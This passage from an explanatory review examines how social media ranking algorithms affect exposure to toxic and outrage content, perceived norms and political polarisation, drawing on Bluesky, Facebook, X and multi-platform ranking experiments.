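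The researchers then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether the drop in engagement meant users were worse off. They varied the toxicity of the posts, recorded whether people clicked to see the comments, and asked how much money each person would want for reading similar posts again. Toxicity made people more curious about the comments, but the researchers concluded that engagement and welfare don't necessarily go together. Removing toxic posts could therefore lose a platform money without leaving its users worse off.

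### Three feeds during an election

The best evidence on ranking comes from Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 active US users, all Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. *Nature* had reviewed and accepted the plan before the experiment began.

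The engagement feed took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and picked those most similar to what the user had engaged with before. According to the supplement, the chronological feed drew on Bluesky's general stream of posts, so it roughly reflected what people on the network were writing.

The team called its third feed "diversified extremity". It started from the same engagement predictions but lowered political posts that were toxic or came from "superposters", who post more than five times in 24 hours, and raised those that were constructive. In a pilot version, the score was the logarithm of a post's likes multiplied by a factor that ran from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one. Because of the logarithm, even this small range meant that a purely toxic post needed about 1,480 likes to tie with a purely constructive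 one that had 1,000. Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself", which is hard to reconcile with this formula.

The team then used language models and the Perspective API to label the content of about 20 million posts. After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed, as Kellogg Insight reports. A summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website gives these further figures, all relative to the chronological feed:

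| Content | Change with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Moral outrage | up to 79.2% more after the election |
| Toxic posts | 13% to 17% more |
| Negative emotion | 7.6% to 14.7% more |
| Positive emotion | 2.5% to 11.4% less |
| All posts about groups, morality or emotion | 5.1% more before the election, 23.1% more after |

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports increases of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it for outrage and political posts together, but the post-election figure matches only the increase for outrage. Brady and colleagues also treated outrage as an exploratory outcome, outside their main predictions, though they corrected the exploratory tests for multiple comparisons.

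These percentages are relative, so their importance depends on how common the content already was. About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic, so a 17% increase would bring that to 7%, or one more toxic post in every hundred. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people wrongly hold algorithms largely responsible for exposure to problematic content. The Bluesky figures seem to support this for toxic posts, since about six in seven of those in the engagement feed would have appeared anyway. The argument is less convincing for outrage, because ranking accounts for about 44% of the outrage in the feed after the election (79.2 of every 179.2 posts).

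The election can't by itself explain the difference between the feeds, because all three groups experienced it. It may explain why the difference grew, since the engagement feed suddenly had far more political posts to choose from. Bluesky was also gaining many new users. In a separate sample, people who had joined since September 2024 expressed 0.29 SD more outrage than users who had joined earlier, but were no more toxic.

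Much of the toxicity came from strangers. At its peak, 15.8% of posts from outside people's networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside them.

The diversified feed contained 6% to 7% less content about groups, morality or emotion than the engagement feed, and less outrage and toxicity. The drop in outrage is more informative than the drop in toxicity, because the formula penalised toxicity but had no term for outrage. The diversified feed also showed slightly fewer constructive posts, although the formula rewarded them. Brady and colleagues traced this to two causes. About a tenth of constructive posts also expressed outrage, so the engagement feed promoted them too. Prolific accounts also wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so penalising those accounts removed some of both.

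### What readers believed about everyone else

Each week, the researchers asked participants what percentage of posts on Bluesky were toxic, and compared the answers with the real share. Before the election, people with the chronological feed guessed about 33 percentage points too high. People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts, but their guesses were about 4 points lower, so slightly more accurate. After the election, there was no clear difference between the two groups.

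Brady and colleagues describe a similar result for all charged content combined as a loss of accuracy. But they calculate accuracy as the guess minus the true share, so when guesses are far too high on average, a lower score means a smaller error. Participants greatly overestimated how much of Bluesky's content was charged, but this experiment gives no sign that engagement ranking made them overestimate it more.

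The results on social norms were also unexpected. Participants rated how appropriate others would find it if they posted toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared these ratings with participants' own views of such posts. Before the election, people with the diversified feed were almost exactly right, people with the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points, and people with the engagement feed, who saw the most toxicity, underestimated it by about 3. (Brady's quoted remark in the Northwestern University release has this last result the wrong way round.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with visible pushback, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and all three errors are small on a 100-point scale.

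The engagement feed did make each party seem more hostile to the other. After the election, its readers rated their own side's dislike of the other party about 3.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than readers of the chronological feed did, and the other party's dislike of their side about 4.5 points higher. The diversified feed didn't significantly reduce either rating. The next section covers affective polarisation, including whether readers' own feelings towards the other party changed.

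*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies on simulated platforms, with 7,295 people. Engagement algorithms overrepresented moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, and those who overestimated this intended to post more of them. A bridging algorithm, which favours content that people on opposing sides both value, reduced these posts but made participants underestimate how common some of them were.

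One possible reason for the difference is that participants in a simulation know almost nothing about the group beyond what they see in the feed. Bluesky users already had strong impressions of the network, and a few weeks of slightly different posts may not have been enough to change them. The field experiment is the better guide to effects on existing users, while the simulations may be more informative about people who are new to a network and have no other information about it.

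### A small group behind most of the toxic engagement

The engagement feed didn't significantly change how often people liked, shared, commented on or wrote charged posts, but this is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Brady and colleagues calculated that, for most kinds of content, their data rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%. The experiment could have missed an effect even if the feed made people 50% more likely to engage with moralised posts. The result therefore doesn't contradict Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' finding that when participants saw less toxic content, they also posted less of it.

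One reason for the imprecision is that few participants engaged with toxic posts. According to the summary on Giglietto's website, only 13.6% ever did, and the most active 5% produced 75% of all toxic engagement. Five percent of the 1,475 people who completed the study would be about 74 people.

A small group like this can affect everybody's feed if the ranking counts reactions instead of people. Suppose a hundred people see an insult and a photograph. Five of them argue under the insult and post ten replies each, while forty of them like the photograph once. The insult has 50 reactions and the photograph has 40, so a feed that ranks by total reactions puts the insult first for all hundred, although 95 of them ignored it. Counting each person once would reverse the order. The diversified feed instead limited the reach of people who post a lot, which doesn't directly affect people who only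 reply or like.

Reducing toxicity didn't seem to spoil people's enjoyment. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed, although they rated the posts themselves as slightly less enjoyable. The three groups logged in about equally often, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day, so this shows little about which feed people would abandon. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did find a drop in engagement, and their study is the better guide to what a platform might lose. The loss might be smaller for a platform that fills the gaps with other popular posts, as the diversified feed did.

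### How far the Bluesky results carry

Bluesky leans left, and the largest effects came in the two or three weeks after Donald Trump won. Its users may have been unusually angry then, which would have given the engagement feed angrier posts to promote. Milli and colleagues also found angrier tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline in early 2023, well away from a presidential election, so the effect on outrage isn't confined to Bluesky. But its size could easily differ on other platforms, and perhaps by party, since Epstein and colleagues found evidence that X's ranking suited Democrats' values worse than Republicans'.

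The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves. They modelled it on Twitter's published code, but it had no equivalent of X's heavy penalties for posts that people are likely to report or mark "not interested". The experiment shows that ranking by engagement can amplify outrage, but it doesn't measure how much any company's feed does so today.

The eight-week experiment was long enough to measure what a feed shows people, but probably too short to show whether it changes their habits. People might pick up the tone of their feed over years, or they might get tired of it and leave. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Like other experiments that change only a few people's feeds, it also couldn't show how the people who write the posts would adapt.

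### A viral post about a true abuse

Amplifying moral outrage can do good. Suppose a care worker posts a genuine video of a colleague hitting an elderly resident. Thousands of people reply in fury, an engagement-ranked feed shows the post to millions more, and the police open an investigation that the home's managers had avoided for a year.

The amplification of outrage therefore does not by itself measure harm. The 79.2% from Bluesky would include a post like this one as well as unfair ones. But the ranking deserves only limited credit for spreading it, because it would have promoted a convincing fake just as widely.

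If the diversified feed classed the posts as political, which for this feed includes major social issues, it would treat them unevenly. A measured account of the abuse that ends in condemnation might count as constructive and move up. A furious post by the resident's daughter, full of swearing, would move down, although she has more right to be angry than anyone. The care worker would also lose reach if she posted the evidence in a thread of ten posts, because that would make her a superposter for the day.

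A better approach might be to lower the scores of repeated posts about the same event, as X already does for repeated posts by the same author. A reader needs to see the video once, and the next forty posts calling the colleague a monster add nothing to what she knows, though each may draw as many replies as the first. Lowering their scores would keep the original report in the feed and show fewer of the posts that follow it, without anyone having to decide whether the anger was justified. But a later post might show that the video was misleading, so the rule would need an exception for new information, which is much harder for a program to recognise than anger.

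## Whether ranking algorithms polarise users politically

Readers of Bluesky's engagement feed came to see the two American parties as more hostile to each other, but people can believe that without becoming more hostile themselves. Greater hostility would be a rise in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on issues. Experiments that switched a feed's ranking on or off have found no change in affective polarisation, though one found that X's ranking made people's opinions more conservative. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such short experiments about polarisation that has built up over decades.

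### Measuring polarisation

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the person's own. A Democrat who gives the Democrats 75 and the Republicans 35 has a gap of 40. Her gap would grow to 50 if she either lowered the Republicans to 25 or raised the Democrats to 85, so a wider gap alone doesn't show whether people like their own party more or the other party less.

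In a blog post on the Facebook experiments described below, Cunningham (2023) cites figures from Boxell and colleagues on how much more warmly Americans feel towards their own party than towards the other. The average gap grew from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, almost entirely because people felt colder towards the other party. The rise equals 1.1 standard deviations (SD) of the 1978 answers, which makes one SD about 23 points.

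Ideological polarisation depends on how groups move relative to each other. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of opinion about immigration, where 10 is the most restrictive, Democrats average 3 and Republicans 7. If Democrats move to 2 and Republicans to 8, the distance between them grows from 4 to 6. If both groups move up a point, to 4 and 8, both have become more restrictive but the distance is still 4.

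A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by a ranking algorithm, which learns what a user agrees with and leaves out the rest. The term describes what people see rather than what they think, so someone can be in a filter bubble without disliking anybody. A feed can also make someone dislike the other party by constantly showing them its most offensive members, which is the opposite of a filter bubble.

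Extreme echo chambers seem to be fairly uncommon on Facebook. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed what active adult users in the US saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of this content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political. The researchers classified sources rather than posts, so a conservative user's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for a conservative friend.

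### Turning off parts of Facebook's ranking

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), no technology company had formed such a partnership before. Meta didn't pay the academics and had no power to block publication. Three of the experiments each changed one thing about the feeds of randomly chosen users from late September to late December.

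In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some participants' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones, and those participants used the platforms less. NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which works out at about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023), the chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, it also contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends.

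In another experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this cut the proportion of political news by more than half and the amount of content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also removed accurate news, and *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that removing reshares made people less knowledgeable about the news.

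Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users and showed a randomly chosen half of them fewer posts from like-minded sources. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this half saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and the rest went to sources from the other side. Users in the first half also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see, which worked slightly against the change.

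None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarisation. Cunningham puts all the estimates below 0.03 SD (roughly 0.7 points on the thermometer), with a margin of error of about 0.03 SD either way. Polarisation on issues didn't measurably change either. In the like-minded experiment, seven of the eight main outcomes were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was less precise, but people's choice of candidates may have fitted their ideology slightly better when they saw fewer like-minded sources, the opposite of what a critic of echo chambers would expect.

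Researchers have disagreed about the algorithm that the chronological feed was compared with. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. These emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feeds, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings in a reply.

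Both sides have a point. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because the emergency measures applied to everyone with a ranked feed, but the experiment tested an unusually cautious version of the ranking. The letter was about misinformation, but the same concern applies to polarisation. If Facebook's everyday ranking divides people more than the emergency version did, switching it off in an ordinary month might have had a larger effect. Cunningham adds that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began.

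In four experiments published in 2025, Liu and colleagues tested the effects of filter bubbles on nearly 9,000 people, who used a custom-built site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. The researchers altered YouTube's own recommendations so that some people got a balanced choice and others a slanted one. Even heavy slanting had only limited effects on opinions about policy. This partly addresses a limitation of the like-minded experiment on Facebook, in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons. They acknowledged that increasing exposure might polarise people more than reducing it would depolarise them. But the YouTube experiments involved only short exposure, so they didn't test the effects of years in a filter bubble.

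### Turning X's ranking on

Experiments that turn ranking off test people who may have used a ranked feed for years. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues could also study the effect of turning ranking on, because 24% of the users they recruited still used the chronological feed. They assigned users to feeds at random, regardless of which one they had used before. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

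Among people who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

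Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the same index by 0.017 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

This one-sided shift of opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the distance between the parties grew, and X's ranking increased ideological polarisation without making people dislike the other side more. But Gauthier and colleagues consider their sample too small to test differences between such groups reliably.

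The algorithm showed people more political content than the chronological feed did, especially conservative content. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The change in Democrats' feeds doesn't fit the idea of a filter bubble, since conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content they saw.

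The tilt may not have been deliberate. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, and that this content happened to be more conservative at the time. On this view, the same kind of ranking could push opinion to the left in another country. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform.

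Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. For example, a man may follow an activist he discovered through the algorithm. If he then goes back to the chronological feed, the algorithm's other suggestions disappear, but he still sees the activist's posts.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the other group. That figure comes from the small minority who installed a browser extension, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

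Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it, and people who make that choice may react differently to what they see. The results held after adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

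### How extreme users gain rank

X's ranking may have favoured one side in 2023, but a ranking algorithm could also push the two sides apart. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows how this could happen even if the algorithm has no information about politics.

In their model, people want to learn about something uncertain, such as the benefits of a vaccine. Their beliefs are scattered around the truth in a bell curve, and so are the articles on offer. Most people prefer to click on articles from their own side of the question, and everybody is more likely to click on articles near the top. After reading an article, some people "highlight" it, which means liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to what they already believe. The algorithm then ranks the articles:

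Popularity = clicks + η × highlights

Here η (eta) is the extra weight that the platform gives to a like or share. The crucial assumption is that people with extreme beliefs are more active. In the simplest version of the model's formula, the chance that someone ever highlights articles is

1 − e^(−d²/2)

where *d* is how many standard deviations their belief is from the middle. This gives 12% for someone half a standard deviation away, 39% at one and 86% at two.

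Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 10 shares, and an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 30 shares. If the algorithm ranks by clicks alone, the moderate article leads by 100 to 60. If each share counts as five clicks, the extreme article leads by 210 to 150. The extreme article ranks first whenever a share counts as more than two clicks. Its higher position then brings it clicks from people who would otherwise have read the moderate article, and some of them share it too.

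In the model, raising η increases engagement, but it also widens the gap between what the two sides read and moves both further from the truth. Showing each side its own ranking widens the gap further. If moderate people are as likely to share as extreme ones, a higher η instead improves the ranking, because most people's beliefs are near the truth and so most shares go to accurate articles. Germano and colleagues think this may be the case for subjects like consumer reviews.

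In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption and then the prediction. They first had 432 Americans choose articles about immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policy. About half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the rest.

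Another 1,534 people then chose from lists of articles that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everybody the same list. The other had separate lists for left, centre and right, and counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 clicks. With the second version, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less often on centrist ones, while the choices of people in the centre didn't change.

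The prediction held, but the experiment used a very strong dose. It also changed the weight on sharing and the separate lists at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, the separate lists mattered more. The researchers measured what people clicked on, which may have no lasting effect on what people think.

In January 2018, Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave more weight to reactions such as shares and comments and less to clicks. Germano and colleagues used Italian surveys from the months before and after the update to compare people who relied on the internet for their political opinions with people who didn't. The first group became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from a baseline of 36% in the whole sample. Their affective polarisation rose by 0.067 on a scale with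 a standard deviation (SD) of 0.57, or about 0.12 SD. (The paper gives 0.9 SD, which doesn't match its own figures.) In American surveys, Facebook users became up to 7 points more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative.

This evidence includes effects that experiments on individual feeds miss, because Facebook changed the ranking for everyone at once. But it is weaker evidence of cause. The Italian surveys didn't ask about Facebook, so the researchers relied on internet use as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the rise in extreme positions became clear only from the third month after the update. The results held when the researchers excluded January to March, but the election's aftermath may still have affected people who got their politics online differently from others. The American surveys came at irregular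 intervals, which makes it hard to check whether the two groups were already moving apart.

### What the null results leave open

X's ranking algorithm changed users' political opinions, but people who had already been using it didn't change back when it was switched off. An experiment that switches off ranking and finds no change therefore shows that ranking has no effect only if switching it off would undo any earlier effect within the length of the experiment.

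Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same persistence may explain the null results on Facebook. This is plausible for the chronological feed, which still showed people the accounts they had collected while the ranking was on. It is less convincing for the like-minded experiment, which reduced posts from the friends, pages and groups people had chosen. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. Persistence can't explain why affective polarisation stayed the same on X, because polarisation didn't rise even when people switched the algorithm on.

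A better explanation for that result may be that the experiments were too short. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the average growth in the American thermometer gap at 0.6 points a year. Participants in the Facebook experiments answered the surveys after about six weeks on average. Even if ranking had caused all of the growth, six weeks without it would have prevented less than a tenth of a point, and the experiments could detect only effects of about 0.7 points or more. An effect that large was possible only if leaving the ranked feed also reversed some of the growth from earlier years. Experiments that reranked hostile or bridging posts have changed feelings about the other party within months (see the next section), but they altered feeds specifically for that purpose.

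These experiments, like others that change only a few people's feeds, also do not measure how ranking affects the people who write the posts. Suppose a senator learns that insults reach more people than posts about policy, and starts posting more insults. Followers with chronological feeds see them too. If these followers and those with ranked feeds become angrier by the same amount, the experiment finds no difference, even though ranking led the senator to post more insults. Milli and colleagues make this point about the study by Guess and colleagues.

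Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments would measure, because they were short, changed little of what people saw and left their friends' feeds the same. An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or between about a quarter and a half of the growth in polarisation since 1978. He also calls the results consistent with social media having caused all of that growth, which would need an effect near the edge of the margin of error. He says these multipliers are rough guesses, and they show only how little the experiments rule out. They are not evidence that social media has any effect, since if the effect in the experiments was zero, multiplying it would still give zero.

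Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether avoid some of these problems, because they also remove the accounts that people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. People paid to stay off Facebook for a month scored 0.16 SD lower on an index of polarisation, but Cunningham found that about half of this difference came from a question about how often they had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The two measures of affective polarisation in the index didn't change significantly.

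### Other causes of polarisation

Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the growth in American polarisation, mainly because of evidence from outside the experiments. The growth began decades before social media existed. Boxell and colleagues report that between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most in the demographic groups least likely to use the internet, such as older people. If feeds were the main cause, we would expect it to have grown most in the groups that use the internet most.

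The comparison between age groups is good evidence about the period before 2012, and it counts against blaming the internet for the whole rise in polarisation. But it can't show what ranking has added in the past decade. Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm only in 2016, Facebook changed its ranking to favour shares and comments in 2018, and older people have joined social media in large numbers since 2012.

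Boxell and colleagues compared about a dozen countries between 1978 and 2020 and found that affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others, with no clear connection to internet access. Facebook was popular in many of these countries, so its ranking can't be enough to polarise a country by itself. It might still worsen polarisation where politics is already bitter.

Cable news is a strong alternative explanation for polarisation in the US. One study that Cunningham cites estimated that cable channels could explain a rise in polarisation about as large as the actual rise between 2000 and 2008. He guesses that social media accounts for about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, and that cable television and political talk radio are each similarly important for partisan news. Other possible causes include the realignment of the American South, where conservative white voters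 moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, and changes in how the parties choose their candidates.

These causes are hard to separate from ranking. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that journalists and politicians carry what happens on X into newspapers and parliamentary debates. A television host can build a programme around a post that X's algorithm made famous and anger viewers who have never opened the app. Comparing people who use social media with people who don't would miss this effect, because both groups would become more polarised.

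## Feeds ranked for less hostility or more common ground

The experiments in the last section mostly compared the platforms' own rankings with a chronological feed, neither of which was designed to make politics less hostile. Researchers have since built feeds for that purpose, some of which rank hostile posts lower while others favour posts that appeal to both parties. Two large field experiments suggest that such feeds reduce affective polarisation a little. The evidence is better for ranking hostile posts lower than for promoting common ground.

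### Reranking a live feed from the browser

Researchers can reorder someone's X feed without X's agreement by using a browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser. When someone opens X in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' own server, which scores them and returns them in a new order. The page then shows them as if X had ranked them that way.

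Sending posts away to be reranked slows the feed down, which could annoy people and distort the results. Researchers therefore also send the control group's posts away, but return them in their original order.

The method has two big limitations. It doesn't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens. The extension can rerank only the posts the platform has already sent, often about 50, so it can't move up a good post that X ranked 500th. Researchers can add posts collected elsewhere, but they have far fewer to choose from than the platform does.

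### How a bridging score orders posts

A bridging algorithm scores posts by how well they appeal to both sides. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares how two online public consultation platforms calculate this score. Polis, which informed ride-sharing policy in Taiwan, groups users by how they vote and multiplies the groups' approval rates. Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate from any group.

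Suppose 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans see three posts:

| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Total likes | Product of rates | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a joke about a Republican senator | 48 (80%) | 2 (5%) | 50 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B: a plan for new bus lanes | 24 (40%) | 16 (40%) | 40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| C: a veteran's story | 18 (30%) | 24 (60%) | 42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

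Ranking by likes puts the joke first, while both bridging scores put it last. Multiplying the two parties' like rates puts the veteran's story first, because it has more pairs of fans from opposite parties (18 × 24 = 432) than the bus lanes post (24 × 16 = 384). Scoring each post by the lower of the two rates puts the bus lanes post first, because at least 40% of each party likes it.

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose half of these people live in a city and half in the countryside, and all 40 who like the bus lanes live in the city. The plan bridges the parties, but if the groups are city and countryside, its lowest approval rate is zero. Blair and colleagues propose treating every other comment as a possible dividing line between the people who approve of it and the people who don't. They would average a post's score over all these lines, so nobody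 would have to decide in advance that party is the division that matters.

### Moving partisan hostility up or down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 American partisans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline without reranking.

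In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and about one in ten met this standard.

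The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, and people saw 23% more than the control group.

Those who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group on the 100-point thermometer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more hostility rated it 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Each interval nearly reaches zero, but chance is a less plausible explanation for opposite shifts in two separate experiments than for either shift alone. Surprisingly, adding 23% had about as large an effect as removing 91%. Perhaps a few prominent insults cause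 most of the effect, or perhaps the estimates are too rough to compare.

In short surveys inside the feed, reported anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when participants saw less hostility and rose by about 5 when they saw more. The survey after the experiment found no lasting difference. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

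Engagement didn't change significantly. People liked 4.2% of posts in the less hostile feed, against 5.0% in its control group, and 5.5% in the more hostile feed, against 4.5% in its control group. Both differences would fit the concern that reducing hostility lowers engagement, and the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

This experiment found an effect, but Meta's experiments did not, though they could have detected an effect of two degrees. Walter Quattrociocchi offers a possible explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. He suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This seems plausible, but the experiments also differed in platform and year, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was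 less than 5% political.

### Five feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of feeds for much longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two feeds of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, randomly assigning 9,386 people to one of the feeds or a control group.

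In the table, an asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level, and a negative number for polarisation means less of it.

| Feed | What it did | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging language | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Bridging language, less toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and the like | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
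| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

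The polarisation index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from roughly 40, but this is significant only at the looser 10% level. People seem to have warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by similar amounts, so some of the change may be lost enthusiasm for their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

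Tested individually, only two feeds significantly reduced polarisation, the one that also demoted toxicity and the one that added news. The two that relied only on common ground, bridging language and diverse approval, had the smallest estimated effects. The differences between the feeds could easily be chance, and Stray and colleagues found that the two bridging-language feeds weren't statistically distinguishable. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that bridging alone reduces polarisation. The experiment also didn't test bridging as Polis practises it, because it used language classifiers to judge posts instead of counting likes from each party.

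The overall drop of 0.027 SD is a little over twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in forty. But Stray and colleagues had preregistered ten main outcomes. If the feeds had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would look significant about 40% of the time. All five feeds pointed in the same direction, but this is only somewhat reassuring because they shared one control group, and a fluke in that group would have shifted all five estimates. The effect also roughly halved, and lost its significance, when the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the feeds changed. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is probably the best reason to believe the finding.

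The evidence that the feeds worsened user experience is statistically stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation. The user experience index was based on questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of the news and stereotype feeds. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news is often depressing, surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and these feeds added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The feed that demoted toxicity didn't significantly worsen user experience, which makes it the most attractive of the five.

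Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much violence the other side supports. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

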